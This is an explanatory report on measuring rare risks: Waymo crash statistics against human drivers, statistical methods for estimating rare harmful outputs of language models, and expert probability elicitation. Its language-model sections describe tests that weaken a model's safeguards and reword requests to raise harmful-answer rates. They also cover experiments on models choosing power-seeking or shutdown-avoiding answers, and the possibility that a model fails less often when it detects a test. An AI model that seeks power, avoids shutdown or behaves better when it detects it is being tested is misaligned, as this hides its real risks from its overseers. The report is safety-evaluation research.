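Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each one. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68%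 lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

This comparison covers milder crashes than Waymo's own figures do, so the two percentages need not match. Both methods show a large reduction even though they account for unreported human crashes differently, so reporting differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

The IIHS researchers still relied on descriptions written by the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to identify from such descriptions which car hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car hit the other car. The model gave the same answer in only seven, apparently because it followed the company's wording.

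### Why deaths are still too rare to compare

At the death rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used, 220 million miles of driving would lead to about 2.4 deaths. A fleet with the same rate would still have no deaths over that distance about 9% of the time, so even a record of no deaths would not have been conclusive evidence in March that the fleet was safer than human drivers.

Waymo vehicles have been involved in at least three fatal crashes, though Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a speeding SUV caused a six-car pile-up that killed one person. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes it as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in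 more crashes* (2026) reports that a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo in Arizona in 2025, and that a pedestrian died in a crash involving a Waymo and other vehicles in Dallas in August 2026.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately but includes them in "serious injury or worse". That category contains three crashes, so Waymo's cars were in at most three fatal crashes in the five cities by June, unless Waymo was still waiting for a police report on another. The two known fatal crashes are those in San Francisco and Arizona. The data don't cover Dallas.

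Leaving out driverless cars' crashes that were someone else's fault would make the comparison unfair, because the human figures include drivers who were hit while stopped. But fault matters for judging the software. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 recent crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

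Whether two fatal crashes in 271 million miles is a low number depends on the benchmark. A fleet with Kalra and Paddock's national rate would average 3.0 deaths over that distance and have two or fewer 43% of the time. The IIHS data give a higher rate. On ordinary roads in Waymo's areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, as the Waymo figure does. A fleet with this rate would average six fatal crashes in 271 million miles and have two or fewer only 6% of the time.

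The second benchmark is the better match. It suggests that Waymo's cars are safer on this measure too, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It offers simulations instead, and their results depend on how accurately they model crashes. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

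### Which human drivers?

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving. But Teoh and colleagues point out that it does not show how the cars compare with people driving as well as they can. They add that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make the cars "safe".

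Critics quoted by Infobae object that the average human also drives an older car, so the comparison may mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this by studying insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the gap, though Waymo had only two injury claims in the study.

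Unreported human crashes matter more. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures.

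Another problem is that about half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction in crashes, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%.

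### New software and new roads

Waymo combines miles driven by many versions of its software, although Jang's pricing paper treats each release as a sudden change in the risk. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a clear result, and that recent driving makes up much of the total.

Waymo's published totals allow a rough check of whether recent versions are worse than the long-run average. Between March and June 2026, the estimated number of injury crashes avoided rose from 707 to 841. Human drivers would have had about 160 injury crashes over the 50 million miles driven in that period, so the reduction was roughly 80% to 86%, assuming Waymo did not revise its earlier figures. There is no sign that recent versions are worse than average, but a single version that ran for a few weeks could still have been.

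Crash rates are harder to estimate in new cities, because the cars have driven few miles there. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin result is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Chance can also make the cars look safer than they are. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

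Insurers face this problem when they set a price for a new city. Jang's pricing model combines each city's own record with the average for all cities, and gives the city's own record a weight of between 12% and 46%. Even in cities where Waymo has driven for years, most of the estimate therefore comes from the average for all cities. None of this driving was in heavy snow, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them.

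### One fault in every car

The intervals assume that crashes happen independently. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but Waymo's cars share software, so a bad update or a cyberattack could affect thousands of them on the same day. Kalra and Paddock listed cyberattacks among the new risks that driverless cars might bring.

If the danger is that a software update causes a fleet-wide failure, exposure should be counted in updates rather than miles, because each update is a new trial. If a company has released 30 versions without such a failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next version causes one is about 10%, whether its cars have driven 3 million miles or 300 million. The company can lower the risk by sending each update to a few cars first, but its crash rate per mile is almost no help in judging how well that works.

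### What made the risk measurable

Some of the conditions for measuring the risk of driverless cars existed before the cars did. Whether an airbag inflated is a clear yes-or-no outcome, and police forces and transport agencies had recorded human drivers' crashes and mileage for decades. Since 2021, American regulators have also required companies to report crashes involving automated cars.

Mileage was less certain, because no national rule makes companies publish it. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes serious enough to report to the police among driverless cars run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo, but could not calculate a crash rate. They could calculate one for Waymo only because it chose to release its mileage.

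The public also had to accept some failures while the evidence accumulated. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and drove only about 74,000 driverless miles there that year, far fewer than the 3.9 million that was Kalra and Paddock's lowest figure for injuries. They were right that testing could not settle the matter before release, and the release eventually produced the data. This was tolerable because a single crash harms few people and the company can stop or change the cars afterwards. Even so, Uber's test programme shut down after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path.

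### Counts without exposure

The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with another 186 by early October 2026. Waymo's mileage grew faster than its crashes. It drove about 5 million driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2024 and about 62 million in the following 18 months, so the rate fell from roughly 14 crashes per million miles to no more than 6.5. Part of that fall may be due to a June 2025 rule change that let companies stop reporting the most minor crashes.

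Public databases of AI incidents usually count failures without recording how much the systems were used. For example, The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes how a car hit a stationary Waymo from behind in Atlanta and how badly a passenger was hurt, but not how far Waymo's cars had driven. A reader can look up that mileage elsewhere, but to estimate how often chatbots give harmful advice, she would need to know how many relevant conversations took place and what share of the failures anyone reported. If the number of entries about chatbots doubles in a year, the chatbots may have become twice as dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have paid more attention.

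Counts can still show which kinds of failure are unusually common or rare. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it could include companies that publish no mileage. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was between a fifth and just over half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers.

Jang also used crashes in which a car is hit from behind as a partial substitute for mileage, because their frequency depends largely on how much the car is on the road. For every 100 times that driverless cars were hit from behind in fairly serious crashes, they hit the car in front about 12 times. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The method would understate how often driverless cars hit others if abrupt braking caused them to be hit from behind more often, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

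## Rare failures of language models: sampling and extrapolation

A company can get more trials of a language model simply by running it again, without the extra miles of driving that a driverless car needs, so it can easily count moderately rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million answers is still too rare to count in this way for more than a few queries, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates from far fewer answers.

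Most estimates of rare failures start with the per-query failure probability, the chance that a model fails in a specified way when given one fixed query. This probability applies to one wording of the query, one version of the model and one setting for how randomly the model picks its words.

### The cost of plain sampling

The direct way to estimate this probability is to send the query n times and count the failures. If the true probability is p, the count averages np and typically varies by about √(np), so the relative error is about:

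1 ÷ √(np)

Estimating the failure rate on one query with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If the model fails once in 10,000 answers, the tester needs about a million answers, and if it fails once in a million, she needs about 100 million. She has to repeat the sampling for each query.

Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 answers per request, but even that many give only rough estimates for rare failures. A request with a true failure probability of one in 10,000 would produce no harmful answers about 37% of the time. If a request produced ten harmful answers, its failure probability could be from 0.05% to 0.18%.

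Many tests are smaller than that. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini had no failures in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, this only puts the failure rate below about 0.1%. If an old model and a new one both have no failures, the test also can't show whether the new one is safer. The paper's own example is a model that writes code to compare two secret passwords. The safe code takes the same time whatever the passwords are, while a plain equality test can leak information through its timing. Typically, neither the original model nor a version trained to write the safe code failed in 2,000 runs. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had made the failure rarer.

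### Importance sampling

Importance sampling saves effort by drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often and then correcting for the alteration. The tester first makes a version of the model with weaker safeguards. She sends it the query n times, and a judge marks each answer as a failure or not. For each failure, she works out how probable that exact answer was under the original model and under the altered one. She can do this because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The first probability divided by the second is the answer's weight. Her estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of answers:

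estimate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ [P(answer, original model) ÷ P(answer, altered model)]

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the altered one fails once in ten, with every harmful answer 1,000 times more likely. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001. In 500 answers the tester will see about 50 failures, so her estimate will be about 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Its typical error is 13% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need more than half a million answers to be as accurate.

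The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions would approach the true probability, as long as the altered model can produce every answer that the original can. A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the harmful answers come in two forms that are equally likely under the original model, and the altered model produces the first form 10% of the time but the second only once in 100,000 answers. The tester will almost always see only the first form in her 500 answers, so her estimate will be about half the true value, and she will have no way to tell from those answers that it is too low. About once in 200 attempts, the second form will turn up with a weight of 5, and her estimate will jump to 1%, a hundred times too high.

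Long answers make the problem worse, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its words. If one model gives each of 100 words a probability 10% higher than the other model does, the ratio for the answer is nearly 14,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, argue that a good altered model has to make all the ways of failing more likely, and by similar factors.

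### How well importance sampling has worked

Angell and colleagues adjust the model's internal state as it writes and blend the altered model with the original to keep the two close. They chose the blend for each model using a tenth of their 313 requests. For all five models, they compared estimates from 1,000 altered answers per request with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers. The estimates mostly agreed with the counts, and the method generally matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The check is weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful, because it left out requests with no harmful answers in 10,000 and because counts of one or two are very imprecise.

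They also tried the method on two milder failures, flattering the user and inventing facts, with 20 leading questions for each. The saving was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

The ordinary counts showed how many requests look safe only because testers ask once. Phi-4, for example, gave a harmful answer to 1% of the requests when asked each one once, and to 27% at least once when asked each one 10,000 times.

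Because the estimates needed less computation, it also became practical to study how wording affects them. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. For a request about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimate rose from 5 × 10^-12 to 0.15%. The higher figures are fairly trustworthy, because plain sampling of the riskiest rewordings agreed with the estimates. Plain sampling could never check the estimate of 5 × 10^-12, and an estimate could also be that low because the altered model missed one form of harmful answer.

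Reichherzer and colleagues studied models that developers had trained further to suppress a particular failure. They altered each model by reversing the change that this training made. In the password example, 1,024 answers from the altered model contained 124 failures. They either applied the weighting described above to these failures, or worked out how quickly the failure rate fell as the alteration got smaller and extended that trend back to the unaltered model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. With about 1,000 judged answers, they could estimate probabilities down to about one in 100,000.

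The weighting was more accurate for short code that could fail in only one way. For longer code that could fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off, which is the same problem as with the two forms. Extending the trend avoided those large errors, but it assumes that the failure rate keeps falling at the pace measured in the altered model.

Much rarer events can be estimated on small models. Yang and colleagues trained the altered model instead of adjusting it as it ran. They tested more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For one family of events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for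 training. The estimates were still coarse. When each estimate used 128 answers from the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 10^-7 fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

Their method also doesn't require training on examples of the failure. Angell and colleagues, by contrast, need examples of harmful answers to build and tune their altered model, and these are hard to find when the failure is very rare.

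### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. The tester needs a score for how close a case is to failing. She starts with 1,000 random cases and sets a threshold that 100 of them reach. She discards the other 900 and copies the survivors until she has 1,000 cases again. She then changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that would take it back below the threshold. Next she sets a higher threshold that 100 of the new cases reach, and she continues in this way until the survivors are failures. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived:

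P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × P(level 3, given level 2) × …

If one case in ten survives each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million, and the tester has examined thousands of cases instead of many millions.

Text is difficult to change slightly, since replacing one word can alter the whole meaning. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore apply the changes to the numbers that a model computes internally just before it picks its next word. They study a simpler failure than a harmful answer, in which the model's first choice for the next word is one particular word. The model always picks its first choice, so the randomness comes from the input, and they estimate the share of random inputs that trigger the word rather than a per-query failure probability.

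The tests used models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and words with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The true probabilities were known fairly well because earlier researchers had run more than four billion random inputs. Importance sampling methods that search through input text often found no input that triggered the rarest words, so they gave an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombines parts of different internal states as if the parts were independent, avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest words.

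Splitting came closest to the true values on average, although its errors varied more from word to word. Some of its estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a mismatch between the distribution they assumed for the internal states and the real extremes. The random changes can also produce internal states that no actual text would cause. Parulekar and Liu recommend treating the results as a diagnostic aid and checking them against real inputs.

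Splitting can also work without access to a model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) convert lists of random numbers, which they can change slightly, into prompts. They used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers, and it needed as few as 200 answers. Excessive length is a convenient failure to study because every answer can be scored, however far it is from the threshold. But the estimated probabilities depend on the conversion, which determines which prompts come up, so Eshra and colleagues advise against reading their figures as failure rates in real use.

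### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling, which comes from simulations of molecules, redirects computing effort while the model is still writing. It draws every word from the original model, so researchers don't need to build an altered one. As far as they know, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) were the first to apply it to language models, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

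Suppose a tester starts 100 answers to the same query, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses after a few words. At that point, 98 look harmless and two look as if they might turn harmful. She gives each group 50 places, so she drops about half of the harmless-looking answers and makes about 25 copies of each suspicious one. To keep each group's total weight the same, she gives each harmless-looking answer a weight of 0.98 ÷ 50, or 0.0196, and each suspicious one a weight of 0.02 ÷ 50, or 0.0004. The model then continues all 100 answers. If five of the suspicious ones turn out harmful and the rest do not, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. In practice, the tester pauses and regroups many times.

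The estimate is unbiased however she forms the groups, but bad groups make it vary wildly. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small model that writes children's stories, where the failure was a toxic continuation of a given opening. A count of about a million stories put the probability at 1.24 × 10^-5. They then ran each method 40 times with a budget of 14,336 stories per run. The figures for plain sampling below are what theory predicts for the same budget:

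| Method | Average estimate | Spread of single runs (standard deviation) | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.2 × 10^-5 | 2.9 × 10^-5 | 84% |
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 3% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by the judge's score | 1.9 × 10^-5 | 4.8 × 10^-5 | 6% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.1 × 10^-5 | 7.0 × 10^-5 | 91% |
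| Importance sampling as in Angell and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 11% |

The best grouping needs about half as many stories as plain sampling for the same accuracy. It sorts the unfinished stories by the model's internal state at first and switches to the judge's score later. Using the judge's score throughout is worse than plain sampling, because the first few words of a story give the judge little information. Even with the best grouping, the spread of estimates from single runs is larger than the probability being estimated, so one estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Because the researchers tried many groupings, some of the best one's advantage may be luck.

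Importance sampling did worse here than plain sampling would have. Rivals of the method's developers ran this test on a different model and a different failure, so the result doesn't refute the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues found. But it suggests that testers should measure the saving on their own problems before relying on it.

The "true" value in this test is also uncertain. A probability of 1.24 × 10^-5 in about a million stories corresponds to 13 toxic ones, which is consistent with a true probability anywhere from 0.7 × 10^-5 to 2.1 × 10^-5. The data therefore cannot show which of the better methods has the more accurate average.

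The method also worked on larger models. On StrongREJECT requests about illegal goods, Llama-3.1-8B failed in 0.25% of 10,000 sampled answers. With about 1,000 answers per run, weighted ensemble sampling estimated 0.31% on average and importance sampling estimated 0.57%.

### Scoring very small estimates

Ordinary measures of error work badly for probabilities this small. If the true value is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10^-12, which looks almost perfect. Comparing logarithms treats an estimate that is ten times too low the same at every scale, but it gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that avoids both problems. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is:

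q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q) ÷ (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from q to p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The factor in front makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether the true value is 10^-5 or 10^-9. The user chooses α to set how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. The penalty for an estimate ten times too low is the same as for one ten times too high at α = 1.5, and nearly five times as large at α = 2. For any α, this is a proper scoring rule, like those for human forecasts, so an estimator gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

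The method with the lowest penalty depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest penalty on two of the three models and tied with the competing method on the third. At α = 2, the competing method had the lowest penalty because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that an auditor who is mainly worried about missing a danger might prefer the competing method. The auditor could also multiply the more accurate estimates by a safety factor, which would at least make the amount of caution explicit.

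### From tested queries to untested ones

All of this helps with queries that testers already have. A model in use will receive many others, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest failure probabilities. If the tested queries are a random sample of those in use, testers can learn something about the rest from them. If a share F of the tested queries have failure probabilities no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is 1 − F^n. If 1% of tested queries exceed it, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 new queries will too. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to make accurate predictions of this kind about the other 70%.

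But if no tested query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the formula gives a chance of zero for any number of new queries. Jones and colleagues deal with this by extrapolating from the highest failure probabilities in the test. They first convert each query's failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A failure probability of 10^-6 scores −2.63, 10^-4 scores −2.22 and 50% scores 0.37. The score rises with p, and does so without limit as p approaches 1.

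Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main results is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type. In that case, the share S of queries that score above ψ falls exponentially once ψ is high enough, so its logarithm follows a straight line with a negative slope a:

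log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst query in n, they look for the score ψₙ that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so:

−log n = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(log n + b) ÷ a

(The February 2025 version of the paper prints log n − b in the last line, which does not follow from the line before.) Converting the score back into a failure probability pₙ gives:

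−log pₙ = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

This is a power law with a negative exponent, a, so every time n grows tenfold, −log pₙ shrinks by the same factor and the forecast failure probability rises.

Suppose the worst query in 100 fails with probability 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10^-4. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by two thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, −log p will be 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000 and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, giving failure probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer who had never seen a failure probability above one in 10,000 would expect some users to find a query that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

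The forecast depends heavily on the few queries used to make it. If the worst query in 1,000 had failed with probability 3 × 10^-5 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3%, and with probability 3 × 10^-4 it would be 6%. The formula also has no ceiling below 100%, so with enough queries it always predicts that one will fail nearly every time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

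Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 different queries. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these, used it to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual value. They did this with two of Anthropic's Claude models, each before and after safety training.

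As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, not only the highest ten. This is the same as assuming that −log p has a log-normal distribution, so ordinary queries largely determine the forecast for extreme ones. The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Quantity | Extreme value method | Log-normal baseline |
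|---|---|---|
| Error for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error for the share of queries above a high threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error for the chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme value method's forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, which was between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten for forecasts from 1,000 queries, depending on how far they extrapolated.

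A developer would usually prefer a forecast that is too high to one that is too low. The extreme value method is clearly better than the baseline by that standard, but its forecasts were still too low about a third of the time.

To save computing time, the researchers based their main results on the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This is a narrower event than helping to make a weapon, since the same information can be conveyed in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a telltale word. Forecasts of the worst query's failure probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right about whether it would pass 50% in three quarters of cases. Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues both suggest that importance sampling could reduce the computation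 needed for this more realistic kind of measurement.

The method also worked on ordinary use. The researchers gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as acting as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a real task.

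None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries in actual use means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the power law to continue, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of queries.

### What the methods assume

Someone has to define the failure before the test, because the altered model, the closeness score and the judge all depend on what counts as a failure. A developer with a precise estimate for weapons advice therefore learns nothing from it about a failure she has not thought of. Changing the definition later can also make old results unreliable. In the story experiment, Liu and colleagues relaxed the definition of toxicity after sampling, which raised the true probability to 2.9 × 10^-4. Reusing the importance samples gave an estimate of 1.2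 × 10^-4, less than half the true value, because the altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The weighted ensemble samples came from the original model and gave estimates between 2.8 × 10^-4 and 3.3 × 10^-4.

The rarer the failure, the more reliable the judge has to be. Each of these methods estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's outputs, so none of them corrects for false alarms, which can outnumber real failures when those are rare. Angell and colleagues add that a capable model could produce harmful answers that the judge does not recognise as harmful.

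The test queries also have to resemble those the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same source, and suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release. They did not study what happens when test queries differ from those in use. Most of the experiments covered single answers. For longer conversations, Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user as well, which adds another model that may be wrong.

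Finally, estimating real failure rates from tests assumes that the model does not behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test queries as tests, and fails once in a million answers to those queries and once in 1,000 answers to the rest. Its average failure rate in the test will be about one in 10,000. If no query in real use looks like a test to the model, its real rate will be one in 1,000, ten times higher. Collecting more answers to the same queries would make the test estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

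This would affect extrapolation less, because the ten highest scores would come mostly from queries that the model had not recognised. But those queries would still be ten times as common in real use as in the test. In the worked example, the 1.7% forecast for the worst query in 100,000 would therefore apply to the worst in 10,000, and the correct forecast for the worst in 100,000 would be about 6.5%.

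More realistic test queries should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's deployment simulation method estimates failure rates in conversations that resemble real use. According to Eshra and colleagues, the method becomes too imprecise once failures are rare enough, so testers would have to combine realistic conversations with one of the sampling methods above.

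## Structured methods for eliciting probabilities from experts

Sampling can measure how often a language model explains how to attack a hospital's computers, but not how likely criminals are to attempt such an attack or how much damage they would do, because nobody can run those trials. Assessors who need such probabilities usually ask experts. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates for existential hazards and found that researchers often cite badly made estimates even where better ones exist. They recommend wider use of expert elicitation, which means obtaining and combining experts' probabilities by a set procedure.

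### How unaided guesses go wrong

Experts are often too sure of their answers. If an expert gives 100 ranges and says each has a 90% chance of containing the true value, about ten should miss. In a 2018 review of 33 studies that tested experts on questions from their own fields, Colson and Cooke found that less than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. For the others, the gap between their stated probabilities and the actual results was too large for bad luck to plausibly explain.

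The first number an expert sees can also pull her estimate towards it. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, describe this as anchoring, in which people start from an initial value and adjust too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. They then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

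Availability bias occurs when people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly said that the list had more names of the sex with the famous people. An AI expert who has just read about a dramatic incident could overestimate how common similar incidents are for the same reason.

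Vague questions cause errors unrelated to the experts' knowledge. In *Scalable Delphi*, for example, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models in place of human experts and asked how AI would change the ransom that victims of a cyberattack pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom of US$550,000. Eight of the ten simulated experts started from the product of these figures, US$165,000, which is the average over all victims, although the question was only about those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the answers of one of their two panels came within 6% of those from a human panel.

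### Very small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. When a follow-up survey gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. One of the Institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, wrote that the size of the effect surprised the organisers. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller among experts, because most of them had already thought about the question.

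*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests expressing probabilities below 1% as counts, such as 2 in 1,000. It warns against comparing figures such as 1 in 500 and 1 in 700, because some readers think 1 in 700 is the larger risk. An organiser can avoid this by asking experts to give every answer out of the same number, such as 100,000.

Asking experts for counts doesn't help if they can't picture the cases. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get several thousand probabilities from specialists in oesophageal cancer. The disease is uncommon in the Netherlands, and the specialists found it very hard to imagine 100 patients with a particular set of characteristics. When they marked several probabilities on one line from 0 to 1, they tended to space the marks in a visually pleasing way. The researchers also asked them to choose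 between lotteries, but this took too long, and many of the lotteries involved situations that were too rare or unethical to imagine.

A tiny probability can also come from a calculation that is itself wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

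P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the probability of an event at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is seriously flawed. If it is flawed, the event's probability is one in 10,000. Taking both possibilities into account, the overall probability is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. An expert who gives an extremely low probability should therefore also say how likely she thinks it is that her reasoning is wrong.

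### An elicitation from start to finish

Suppose a government wants to know how likely a major AI cyberattack is. The organiser of the elicitation first has to turn this into a question that someone can later settle. She might ask whether, before 1 January 2029, a single attack carried out mainly by AI agents will cause more than US$1 billion in losses according to a named insurance database. She should also name who will decide whether AI agents carried out most of the attack.

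She then tests the wording on a few people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had six experts think aloud while filling in a draft survey. The draft counted any financial loss above US$10 billion as catastrophic. Some of the harms in the survey already cost more than that every year, so the researchers raised the threshold to US$100 billion.

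The experts should know different parts of the problem, such as how attackers work, how hospitals defend themselves and what insurers pay. In practice, organisers often recruit whoever is available. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used a convenience sample of nine cybersecurity experts. People from the same professional circle may make the same mistakes, and averaging their answers won't remove them.

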